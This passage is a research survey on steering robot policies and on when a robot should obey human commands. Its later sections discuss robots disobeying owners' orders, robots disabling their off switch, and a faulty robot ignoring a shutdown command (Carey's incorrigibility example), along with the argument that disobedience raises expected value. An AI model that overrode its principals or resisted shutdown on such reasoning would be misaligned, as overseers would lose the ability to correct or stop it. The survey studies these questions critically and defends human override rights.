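A rough calculation shows how a larger s moves the path away from the policy's usual route. Suppose the policy has learned to pass 12 cm to the right of the bottle, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and the guide favours 30 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Guidance approximately multiplies the policy's probabilities by the guide's raised to the power s. At s = 1, the most probable path passes 14.5 cm from the bottle, about 1.2 of the policy's standard deviations from its usual route. At s = 10, it passes 23.1 cm away, or 5.5 standard deviations from that route, and the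 demonstrations would contain almost nothing like it.

A real network makes this worse because it learned to remove noise from movements similar to its demonstrations. When guidance pushes a half-finished movement far away from them, the network's noise estimates become unreliable, and each bad estimate makes the next one worse. Du and Song credit the discovery of this trade-off to *Inference-Time Policy Steering Through Human Interactions* (2024), by Wang, Wang and colleagues. Their method steers a policy towards a point in space that a person picks. With stronger guidance, the movements followed the person's choice more closely but became less smooth and sometimes incoherent.

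Wang and colleagues' remedy was to repeat each denoising step several times before moving to the next, which produces a movement that fits both the policy and the guidance. Du and Song use four repeats and find that this allows stronger guidance without spoiling the movement. Repeating steps keeps movements valid but does not affect whether the goal is right, so the result can still be a smooth delivery to the wrong bin.

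### Setting the strength

Du and Song choose s by trying several values for each experiment, and usually settle on one between 1.2 and 1.8. When the task was to turn on a switch, raising s increased success at first, but then success fell as the movements became unstable.

On CALVIN tasks with drawers, switches, buttons and doors, DynaGuide produced the requested behaviour in 70% of attempts on average, 8.7 times the rate of the base policy. The base policy's rate is low, at about 8%, mostly because it takes no instruction and chooses fairly evenly among many valid behaviours, so it does the requested one only by chance. Since the base policy had no earlier goal to preserve, the comparison shows only how well the guide can impose one.

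Du and Song also tested poor guidance, using images that showed the drawer or switch in the right position but the robot and other objects placed at random. DynaGuide still succeeded 5.4 times as often as a policy trained to take a goal image as input, whose success rate averaged under 10%. These images were vague rather than wrong. A picture of the wrong drawer would be a much harder test, and the method has no obvious way to handle one.

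DynaGuide can steer a policy toward actions it rarely proposes, which could make wrong guidance more dangerous. When Du and Song removed 99% of the switch-on examples from the policy's training data, DynaGuide still got the policy to turn on the switch 40% of the time, better than picking the best of five of the policy's proposals. A bad guide that can only pick among proposals does little harm if the policy rarely proposes a bad action. DynaGuide weakens that protection because its guidance acts while the policy is generating an action.

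Liu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *VLS*, let the strength vary during the task. A vision-language model divides the task into stages and writes a short program for each one, which scores a proposed movement by, for example, how close it brings the gripper to an object. The gradient of that score R steers the policy. The system also generates a batch of movements at once, pushes them apart early on so that they differ, and copies the high-scoring ones while dropping the others. The strength is

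λ = λ_max / (1 + e^(R/R₀ − 1))

where R₀ is the score of the first movement in the stage. If scores are positive, λ starts at half its maximum and drops to 12% of it once the score has tripled. The policy therefore has more control during the delicate final part of a stage.

The score comes from the guide, so the formula can't detect a wrong goal. Suppose the program rewards getting close to the dirty bin when the user wants the clean one. While the policy keeps the arm away from the dirty bin, the score stays low and the guidance stays strong. Once the arm nears the dirty bin, the score rises and the guidance weakens, just as it would after correcting a real error.

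In its own tests, VLS averaged 94% success on CALVIN for moving cubes and 87% for drawers, switches, buttons and doors. On LIBERO-PRO, it raised the average success of a version of π0.5 from 23.7% to 36.8% across changed tasks and moved objects. On a real arm, it scored 40% on a task with an unfamiliar mug, where the policy alone scored zero. The scoring gave half credit for grasping the right object, so some of that 40% may come from attempts in which the mug never reached the plate. Separate figures for grasps and deliveries would have been more useful for judging whether the original goal was preserved.

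VG-Steer takes its guidance from a recording of one successful attempt. A vision-language model picks out the distances that matter in each phase, such as the gap between gripper and cup, and matches the objects in the recording to those in the new scene. The guidance steers the policy so that these distances change as they did in the recording. Before each adjustment, the system searches for the step size that brings the distances closest to the recorded ones. If no step brings them closer, it leaves the policy's movement unchanged.

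Bucker and colleagues call this last rule a "do-no-harm" guard, but it only checks that a step doesn't worsen the match to the guide's own target. If the system has matched the recorded bin to the wrong bin in the new scene, every step towards the wrong bin passes the check. The search for a step size is still valuable. Average success in tests with changed tasks and moved objects was 26.3% without guidance, 23.8% with a fixed step and an unscaled gradient, and 37.5% with the full method.

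DynaGuide, VLS and VG-Steer all set guidance strength without using a record of how often the guide has been right about the goal. They therefore have the same weakness as arbitration by stated confidence, even though none of them uses a confidence value from the guide.

### Guidance that harms a good policy

Most tests of steering use situations where the base policy does badly. Bucker and colleagues also tested altered objects and altered wording, which π0.5 handles well. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-PRO, including those for their reproduction of VLS.

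| Method | Changed task | Moved objects | Altered objects | Altered wording | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 26.3% | 26.3% | 83.0% | 92.3% | 56.9% |
| VLS, reproduced | 32.0% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 61.5% | 41.7% |
| VG-Steer, objects labelled by the simulator | 40.8% | 34.3% | 65.8% | 75.0% | 53.9% |
| VG-Steer, objects found by a vision model | 24.8% | 24.5% | 47.5% | 55.3% | 38.0% |

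Both methods raised success where the policy was weak but lowered it a lot where the policy was strong. Averaged over all four kinds of change, the robot did better without either method. A second policy, GR00T N1.7, showed the same pattern. When VG-Steer had to find the objects itself, guidance reduced π0.5's success on every kind of change.

Bucker and colleagues have an interest in their own method outperforming VLS, and their reproduction of VLS fell short of its published results. They attribute the shortfall to random variation and to differences in the policy version and in access to the language models. But their own method shows the same harm, which makes the finding more believable.

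This is another case of an overconfident guide. A system that could estimate π0.5's chance of success could switch the guidance off when that chance was high. As a safeguard, VG-Steer activates each distance only when the gripper comes within 15 cm of the relevant object. Bucker and colleagues say this reduces the harm but does not eliminate it.

On their real arm, which used a vision model throughout, guidance did no such damage. They put a cable in 48 positions and tested the arm on each with and without guidance. Near the training positions, the arm succeeded in all nine attempts either way. At moderate distances, guidance raised successes from 8 of 27 to 17 of 27. At the farthest positions, all 12 attempts failed either way, which suggests that guidance can only redirect skills the policy already has.

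The cable, banana and spoon test measured the goal more directly. Without guidance, the arm grasped an object the user hadn't named in 11 of 24 trials and put the named object in the bag in eight. With guidance, it grasped the wrong object in only one of 24 trials and bagged the named object in 15. In the other eight guided trials, it went for the right object but failed to bag it. The guidance had largely corrected the choice of goal, and the main remaining obstacle was the policy's limited skill with unfamiliar objects.

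### Combining plans instead of paths

Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFe-Copilot*, argue that blending two paths destroys the intention behind each. In their example, a driver steers left around an open car door as traffic approaches, and the automatic system has a more cautious plan. A path halfway between the two may serve neither side's purpose. Their system instead gives a vision-language model camera images and a description of the situation in words, such as "strong braking" or "steering to the left". The model infers what the driver wants, then picks the driver's plan or the automatic plan, or proposes a combination.

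They tested it on 40 simulated driving scenarios with a mock human whose plan was right in a set share of cases.

| Mock human right | Accuracy of the system's choices | Share of accepted human plans that were right | Share of right human plans accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 88.2% | 100% |
| 25% | 90% | 80% | 100% |

The system never rejected a good human plan and accepted few bad ones, which is what arbitration should do with an unreliable guide. The last row can't be quite right as printed, though. If the system accepted every right plan and 80% of accepted plans were right, 90% accuracy means the mock human was right in 40% of cases, not 25%.

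In a survey on the same scenarios, 38 people agreed with 92% of the system's decisions. When asked to imagine making the decisions themselves, they said they would have proposed the same plan in 76.9% of cases and thought the system's plan was better than theirs in 8.8%. In a separate test on 180 driving scenarios, the system asked for human input when the automatic planner was uncertain. The collision rate was 38.9%, compared with 46.1% for the planner alone, and route completion was 74.2%, compared with 65.5%.

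None of this tests the claim about intention. Nguyen and colleagues count a plan as right if it avoids collisions and completes the route, so a plan could count as right even if it isn't what the driver wanted. They also don't compare their system with one that blends paths. The evidence for the claim is an argument and the car-door example.

The argument is sound for simple averaging, which can turn two safe actions into an unsafe one. It is weaker against methods that combine probabilities and keep to one of the possible routes. Describing actions in words also loses information. "Steering to the left" fits both a driver avoiding a door and one about to turn left, so the system depends on the model's prediction of the driver's goal. If the model gives the wrong goal a high probability, the car will follow a coherent plan for that goal.

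### Blends with a proof

A more formal approach starts from a written specification of the goal and computes a blend that meets it. Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, model the task as a set of states, with a known probability for each result of each action. They also estimate the human's strategy, meaning how likely the person is to choose each action in each state. The blend is the same kind of probability mixture as before, with the human as the guide. (They write b for the human's weight, but one later formula in the paper swaps the two sources.) The designer sets w for each state. An optimiser then finds the autonomy's strategy that solves

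minimise the largest |blend(a) − human(a)| over all states and actions, so that P(failure) ≤ limit

Here human(a) and blend(a) are the probabilities of action a before and after blending. The blended policy changes the human's choices as little as possible while keeping the chance of failure below the limit.

In their small example, the human chooses evenly between a good and a bad action at each of two decision points, which gives a 25% chance of failure. The limit is 21%. The solution is a blend that takes the bad action 29% of the time, for a failure rate of 20.9%. Even if the autonomy never chooses the bad action, the blend still takes it with probability w × 0.5, so the limit rules out any w above 0.582. Designers usually have to guess such a cap, but here it follows from a model of how unreliable the human is.

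The larger test simulated a wheelchair that had to cross an 8-by-8 grid without hitting a moving vacuum cleaner. The specification required it to arrive safely at least 70% of the time. In the model, one participant's strategy would arrive safely 54.6% of the time, the computed autonomy 90.6%, and the blend 74.7%. The blend changed the probability of any single choice by at most 0.27.

So the blend was less safe than the autonomy would have been alone. This was deliberate, because the method looks for the blend closest to the human's choices among those that are good enough. The blend's safety therefore depends heavily on the limit, since a proof that the wheelchair arrives safely at least 70% of the time still allows it to fail up to 30%.

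The proof also treats the goal as given. The specification names a target cell, and Jansen and colleagues assume that participants issued their commands to reach it. If the user wants a different exit, the method will still steer the wheelchair to the specified one, and the proof will still be valid. The guarantee also assumes that the vacuum cleaner moves as the model predicts and that the user behaves as in the recorded data, which a tired user may not do. Jansen and colleagues calculate that 265 recorded commands would be enough to estimate the human's success rate to within 0.1, with 99% probability. But the blend exceeds its requirement by only 0.047, so an error of 0.1 could matter.

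Scale is another limit, because the exact optimisation worked only for very small examples. A faster version handled the wheelchair's 2,304 states, but it doesn't always find the smallest possible change to the human's choices. A robot arm with cameras has far too many states to list this way.

### Measuring goal preservation

There is no standard test of goal preservation. The measures proposed below all require researchers to record the user's goal before each trial.

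The first measure is the success rate on the original goal with guidance on and off, from the same starting positions. If the arm succeeds in 80 of 100 trials either way, guidance may have changed nothing, or it may have rescued 15 trials and ruined 15 others. The totals don't distinguish these cases, but comparing the trials pair by pair does. The tests should also include situations the policy already handles well, since Bucker and colleagues found the harm there.

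It also matters whether the system recovers after wrong guidance ends. Researchers could push the arm towards the dirty bin for two seconds, set w to 0, and count how often the cup still reaches the clean bin. They would then compare this with the policy's success rate without the push. If the policy succeeds in 80% of trials without the push and 60% with it, the brief error lowered the success rate by 20 percentage points. The cup policy would probably do badly on this test because it has no record of which bin the user chose. Any recovery would have to come from a verifier or another part of the system that stores the instruction.

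Researchers should count wrong-goal completions separately from other failures, because the success rate alone doesn't distinguish them. Suppose two systems both succeed in 70% of trials. In the other 30%, one puts the cup in the wrong bin, while the other stops and waits. The second system's failures are easier to notice and fix.

| Study | Success with guidance on and off | Recovery after wrong guidance | Wrong-goal outcomes counted separately |
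|---|---|---|---|
| Du and Song | Only for the goal the guide was given | No | Yes, in tests with several goals |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | Not in the main results |
| Bucker and colleagues | Yes, including cases the policy handles well | No | Yes, as grasps of the wrong object |
| Chan and Kao | Yes | No | Partly, by scoring completion and choice of block separately |
| Nguyen and colleagues | For completing the route, not for the driver's intention | No | No |
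| Jansen and colleagues | Yes, as calculated from the model | No | No |

None of the six studies measures recovery. Chan and Kao come fairly close, because their commands are short and the VLA then continues by itself, but the seven users in their study were trying to help. Their commands raised success from 10% to 72.5% on putting a banana in a drawer and closing it, and from 16.7% to 93.8% on swapping objects. Jansen and colleagues mention that their participant made some bad choices on purpose and that the blend mostly corrected them, which shows that it resists wrong guidance while the guidance is being given. Nguyen and colleagues also use a mock human to test whether the system rejects a bad plan, but not what the car does after accepting one.

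## Human commands: reliability and authority

The rules for weighting guidance treat a person's command, like a language model's advice, as a signal that may be wrong. But a command is also a decision, which the person may have the right to make even if it is a poor one.

Reliability is how often a command serves the person's own goal, and authority is the person's right to decide. Suppose the cup's owner misreads the labels and names the wrong bin 20% of the time, while the verifier is right 95% of the time. The verifier is more reliable, but only the owner has authority over where the cup goes. If the owner says "dirty bin" and the verifier is confident that the owner wants the clean one, the clean bin is the more reliable choice, but choosing it means overriding the person with the authority to decide.

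A system can learn from experience how reliable its adviser is. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, built an agent that estimates its adviser's reliability and updates the estimate as it works. A person's authority to command the system comes from other sources, such as ownership or law, and it has limits. The owner of a robot arm may make it put a cup in the wrong bin but may not make it swing into a guest.

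### Deferring to someone who may be wrong

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot should let a person stop it. The robot tries to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow or stop it. If the person always stops bad actions and allows good ones, waiting is never worse than the other options. If the person makes mistakes, the best choice depends on how uncertain the robot is.

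A simplified version shows the effect of overconfidence. Suppose delivering the cup is worth 1 if the bin is right and −1 if it is wrong, and stopping is worth 0. Let p > 0.5 be the robot's probability that its bin is right, and let r be the probability that the person judges the proposal correctly.

value of acting = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

value of waiting = pr − (1 − p)(1 − r) = p + r − 1

Waiting is better only if r is greater than p. A robot that is right 80% of the time should therefore defer to a person who is right 90% of the time, which raises the average value from 0.6 to 0.7. But if the robot states 99% confidence, it would bypass the person under the same rule.

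Sometimes bypassing the person is sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that when the robot and the person each see only part of the situation, the robot may have reason to disable the switch even if the person is perfectly rational. In all these models, the person keeps the power to stop the robot only while that power improves the expected result, so authority has no independent role.

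### The case for some disobedience

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extended this reasoning to a series of orders. At each step, the person orders an action and the robot decides whether to carry it out. The value of an action a is

R(a) = θ · φ(a)

where φ(a) is a list of the action's features and θ is a list of weights showing how much the person cares about each one. Only the person knows θ. The person is noisily rational, so the probability of ordering action a is proportional to e^(R(a)/β). Here a larger β means more random orders, the reverse of β in Zurek and colleagues' method.

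The robot estimates θ from all the orders so far, then takes the action with the highest value under that estimate. Milli and colleagues compare it with a blindly obedient robot, which always carries out the latest order, using two measures:

obedience = probability that the robot's action matches the order

autonomy advantage = expected value of R(robot's action) − R(order)

Their argument has four steps:

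1. People sometimes order actions that don't serve their preferences.
2. Their orders still contain information about those preferences, and the robot can combine many orders.
3. Obeying is always one of the robot's options. If its model is correct, choosing the action with the highest expected value therefore does at least as well on average as obeying.
4. The robot gains nothing over obedience when it obeys, so any advantage requires some disobedience.

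They also prove that the best possible robot is blindly obedient only if the person is perfectly rational. As evidence accumulates, a robot whose estimate of θ converges on the true value ends up following only optimal orders. The more mistakes a person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn what the person wants.

Suppose the owner always wants the clean bin but names the wrong bin 20% of the time, and the robot knows this error rate. Each order then changes the odds by a factor of four. After eight orders for the clean bin and two for the dirty one, the odds that the owner wants the clean bin are 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1. If the next order is for the dirty bin, the odds fall to 1,024 to 1, so the robot still correctly uses the clean bin.

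### When a preference is missing

Now suppose the owner made no mistakes. The two cups that went to the dirty bin were chipped, and the owner wants all chipped cups there. If the robot's features don't include whether a cup is chipped, the same ten orders produce the same odds. When the owner next sends a chipped cup to the dirty bin, the robot overrules a correct order with more than 99.9% confidence.

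Milli and colleagues themselves warn that a wrong model of the person's preferences can make the robot overconfident, and so less obedient than it should be.

Simulations tested this with ten possible actions and preferences over ten features. The robot used maximum likelihood, which picks the weights that make the observed orders most probable. With the correct features, it did better than blind obedience and approached the largest possible advantage. Irrelevant extra features made it more obedient, but it still eventually reached that advantage. With features missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than blind obedience. Giving a robot too many features is therefore safer than giving it too few. But the simulated people chose their orders by the same formula that the robot assumed, so real people could cause other problems.

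Two of their theorems concern the choice of estimation method. The first covers how the robot responds to its first order. Suppose the robot's only feature is position, with the clean bin at −1, a drying rack at 0.2 and the dirty bin at 1. A negative weight favours the clean bin and a positive weight favours the dirty one, so no weight makes the rack the best place. Milli and colleagues call an order like "use the rack" dominated, and no robot that acts on its estimate of θ will follow it.

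A maximum-likelihood robot provably follows any first order that isn't dominated, provided the size of the weights is suitably limited. It also follows the first order whenever any other robot of this preference-inferring kind would. A robot that also uses prior beliefs about θ has no such guarantee, because a strong prior can outweigh a single order.

The second theorem covers a wrong assumption about the person's rationality, β. The probability of each order depends only on θ/β, so a wrong β multiplies all the maximum-likelihood weights by the same number, which doesn't change the best action. A robot that also uses a prior is optimal in theory but more vulnerable to this mistake, because a higher β makes it rely less on the orders and more on the prior, which can change its action. The theorem covers only random errors of the assumed kind, so it doesn't apply if the owner consistently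 confuses the two labels.

### Detecting a bad model

Milli and colleagues propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it also estimates θ from that order alone and checks whether it would have chosen the same action. If the proportion of matches is well below 1, the model is probably missing features, and the robot obeys from then on. In their simulations with a ten-order trial period, the test improved results when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't.

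If the owner chose the drying rack in three of ten orders, the robot would match only seven, which would reveal the problem. But the test would miss the chipped cups, because with only two bins, each is the best choice under some weight, so the robot would match every order.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives another case that passes the test. Suppose the robot's software treats setting a cup down and dropping it as the same action. The owner always orders the robot to set the cup down, so the robot predicts every order correctly during the trial period, but it starts dropping cups afterward.

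Carey also shows how much harm a faulty model can do. In one of his games, there is a 5% chance that a sign error in the robot's reward function leads to a loss of 50. This lowers the average result by 2.5, more than the game's maximum gain of 2. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot calculates that ignoring it is better. If engineers hard-code obedience to the command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. This protection fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove or avoid it.

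### A minimum weight or a right of override

One response to the danger of a bad model is a fixed minimum weight for human commands. Suppose the robot and the owner disagree about the bin, and the robot obeys with probability m. If the owner is right in a share q of these disagreements, then

error rate = m(1 − q) + (1 − m)q

| Chance of obeying (m) | Errors if the owner is right in 90% of disagreements | Errors if the owner is right in 10% |
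|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 10% | 90% |

Raising the minimum probability of automatic obedience prevents some of the robot's errors but makes it follow more of the owner's mistaken commands. It is a reasonable hedge when nobody knows whether the robot or the owner is more reliable. Milli and colleagues suggest a temporary version, in which this probability falls to zero over time, but this gives no lasting protection.

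In a linear blend, an owner with a small minimum weight may be unable to change the result. If the owner and the policy choose opposite bins, each 30 cm from the centre, and the owner has 20% of the control, the combined target shifts towards the owner's bin but is still 18 cm from the centre on the policy's side.

With a right of override, the final decision doesn't depend on the robot's estimate. The robot can object and explain why, but if an authorised person confirms the command, w becomes 1. An overconfident robot then wastes the owner's time with unnecessary objections, but it can't impose its choice.

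Suppose ten of the owner's 100 commands are wrong, six from slips of the tongue and four from a mistaken belief about the bins. The robot objects to all ten, and also to ten correct commands. If the owner corrects the slips and confirms everything else, four cups go to the wrong bin. Always obeying would have sent ten to the wrong bin, and so would letting the robot act on its own estimate. However, the robot interrupts the owner 20 times, and the benefit disappears if the owner starts confirming commands without reading the objections.

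Another possibility is to give the robot a bonus reward for obeying. The robot would then disobey only when it estimated that the gain from disobeying was larger than the bonus. But an overconfident robot can overestimate that gain, so even a large bonus doesn't guarantee that the person makes the final decision.

### Which refusals a person can override

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should be able to refuse commands, but must give reasons and let people override some refusals. Anyone who overrides a refusal must have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. If the machine's objection is ethical or legal, the person must also contest it in a dialogue. The table lists the paper's rules, with examples from the paper.

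| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Fetching a sandwich with an empty battery | No |
| Unsafe for the user | A surgeon chooses a risky approach | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | An industrial robot could injure nearby workers | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | A passenger asks a taxi to go off-road | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | A passenger asks a taxi to make an illegal U-turn | Yes |
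| Inefficient | A cleaner is asked to do another robot's job | In an emergency |

Under these rules, the owner can insist on the dirty bin but can't move the arm through a space where someone is standing. Slavkovik and colleagues include the second restriction because bystanders can't consent to the risk.

The paper doesn't apply its rules consistently. In one example, a blind owner tells a robot guide dog to "go" as a driver runs a red light, and the dog refuses. According to the discussion, the owner should not be able to override the refusal, but the table lets users override refusals that protect them. In another example, an assistant refuses to send phishing emails. The table allows an override because the objection is ethical, but the recipients haven't consented to the harm any more than the nearby workers have. Accepting liability doesn't protect them either, so a rule based on who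 bears the risk would be easier to defend.

A person's record can also limit their authority. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that a car could refuse to let people drive at night if too many accidents have happened when human drivers took control then. Reliability would then affect who decides, so someone could lose the right to drive because of an inaccurate record.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a five-step process for deciding when to object. The robot has standing goals, such as keeping its user safe. It interprets the current command, infers the plan behind it, checks the plan against its goals and, if there is a conflict, proposes an alternative, asks a question or refuses. For example, a guide robot could suggest a different route before reaching a crossing that the user can't safely navigate. Suggesting it early preserves the user's destination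 and leaves time to discuss the choice. There would be no time for that if the robot were already at the kerb with a car approaching.

Mirsky wants human designers to keep ultimate control, including over the thresholds at which a robot intervenes. This doesn't necessarily give the user the final decision, because a designer could set a threshold that the user would reject. Mirsky also warns that disobedience can reduce trust even when it leads to a better result.

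### People who follow advice only sometimes

When a person makes the final decision, the robot's objection is advice the person may ignore. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) models this as a mixture of probabilities. The person's habits are the base policy, the machine's suggestions are the guidance, and the guidance weight α is the probability that the person accepts a suggestion.

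They show that correct advice can make things worse. In their example, the user first chooses between a safe route worth 0.5 and a risky route that requires another choice. The right second choice earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1. Without help, the user takes the safe route, but would choose at random on the risky one. An assistant that recommends the risky route and then the right choice produces an average of

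(1 − α)/2 + α²

This beats the unassisted 0.5 only if α is above 0.5. At α = 0.25, the average is about 0.44, because the user sometimes follows the first suggestion and ignores the second. An assistant that accounted for this would recommend the safe route.

*The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) proves that for any partial level of adherence, there are tasks in which recommending the best policy does arbitrarily worse than giving no advice. It also gives an example in which partial adherence does better than either the person or the algorithm alone, because each corrects some of the other's bad choices.

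In Dieckow and Murena's simulations, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its advice. When α was 0.3 or lower, an assistant that estimated acceptance during the task did about as well as one that knew the true value. When acceptance fell over time, the assistant learned to save its suggestions for critical moments. These results come from a small grid world with no human participants, so they don't show how quickly real people lose patience. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (2023) also has the machine advise only in critical situations. The algorithm in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) learns how often a person follows advice and leaves that person responsible for the decision.

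Giving people the final say over an algorithm can reduce profits. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a 2020 field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha, in which merchants overrode 71.24% of an algorithm's recommendations and reduced profitability by 5.77%. But their overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were growing, possibly because the merchants knew things that weren't in the algorithm's limited sales history. A single reliability score for the merchants would not have shown this difference.

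*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) found that an assistant that gave advice and adapted to the user's biases earned more reward than automated alternatives. Combining advice with automation earned still more but lost some safety guarantees.

### Where facts and values come in

The case for disobedience depends partly on how often people's orders fail to serve their own goals, whether the robot's model covers what people care about, and how well its estimates predict their choices, all of which vary between tasks. The case for override depends especially on whether people correct their slips when the robot objects and whether they keep considering its objections.

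Other premises are about values. In Milli and colleagues' model, an order matters only as evidence of what the person wants. Someone who believes adults have a right to make their own mistakes could accept every theorem and still reject a robot that overrules its owner. Users in some shared-autonomy studies preferred to have control, which shows that control matters to them but not how much it should count against a better result.

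Supporters of disobedience can reply that someone who says "dirty" by accident hasn't decided on the dirty bin, so obeying the slip doesn't respect any decision. This is a good reason to check the command, but a much weaker reason to overrule the owner after they have understood the objection and confirmed their choice.

Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now and eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders. They recommend this caution because the robot's model might be wrong, so their reason would not apply to a robot with a perfect model. But if an owner's right to choose the bin rests on authority, the owner would keep that right even if the robot's model were perfect.
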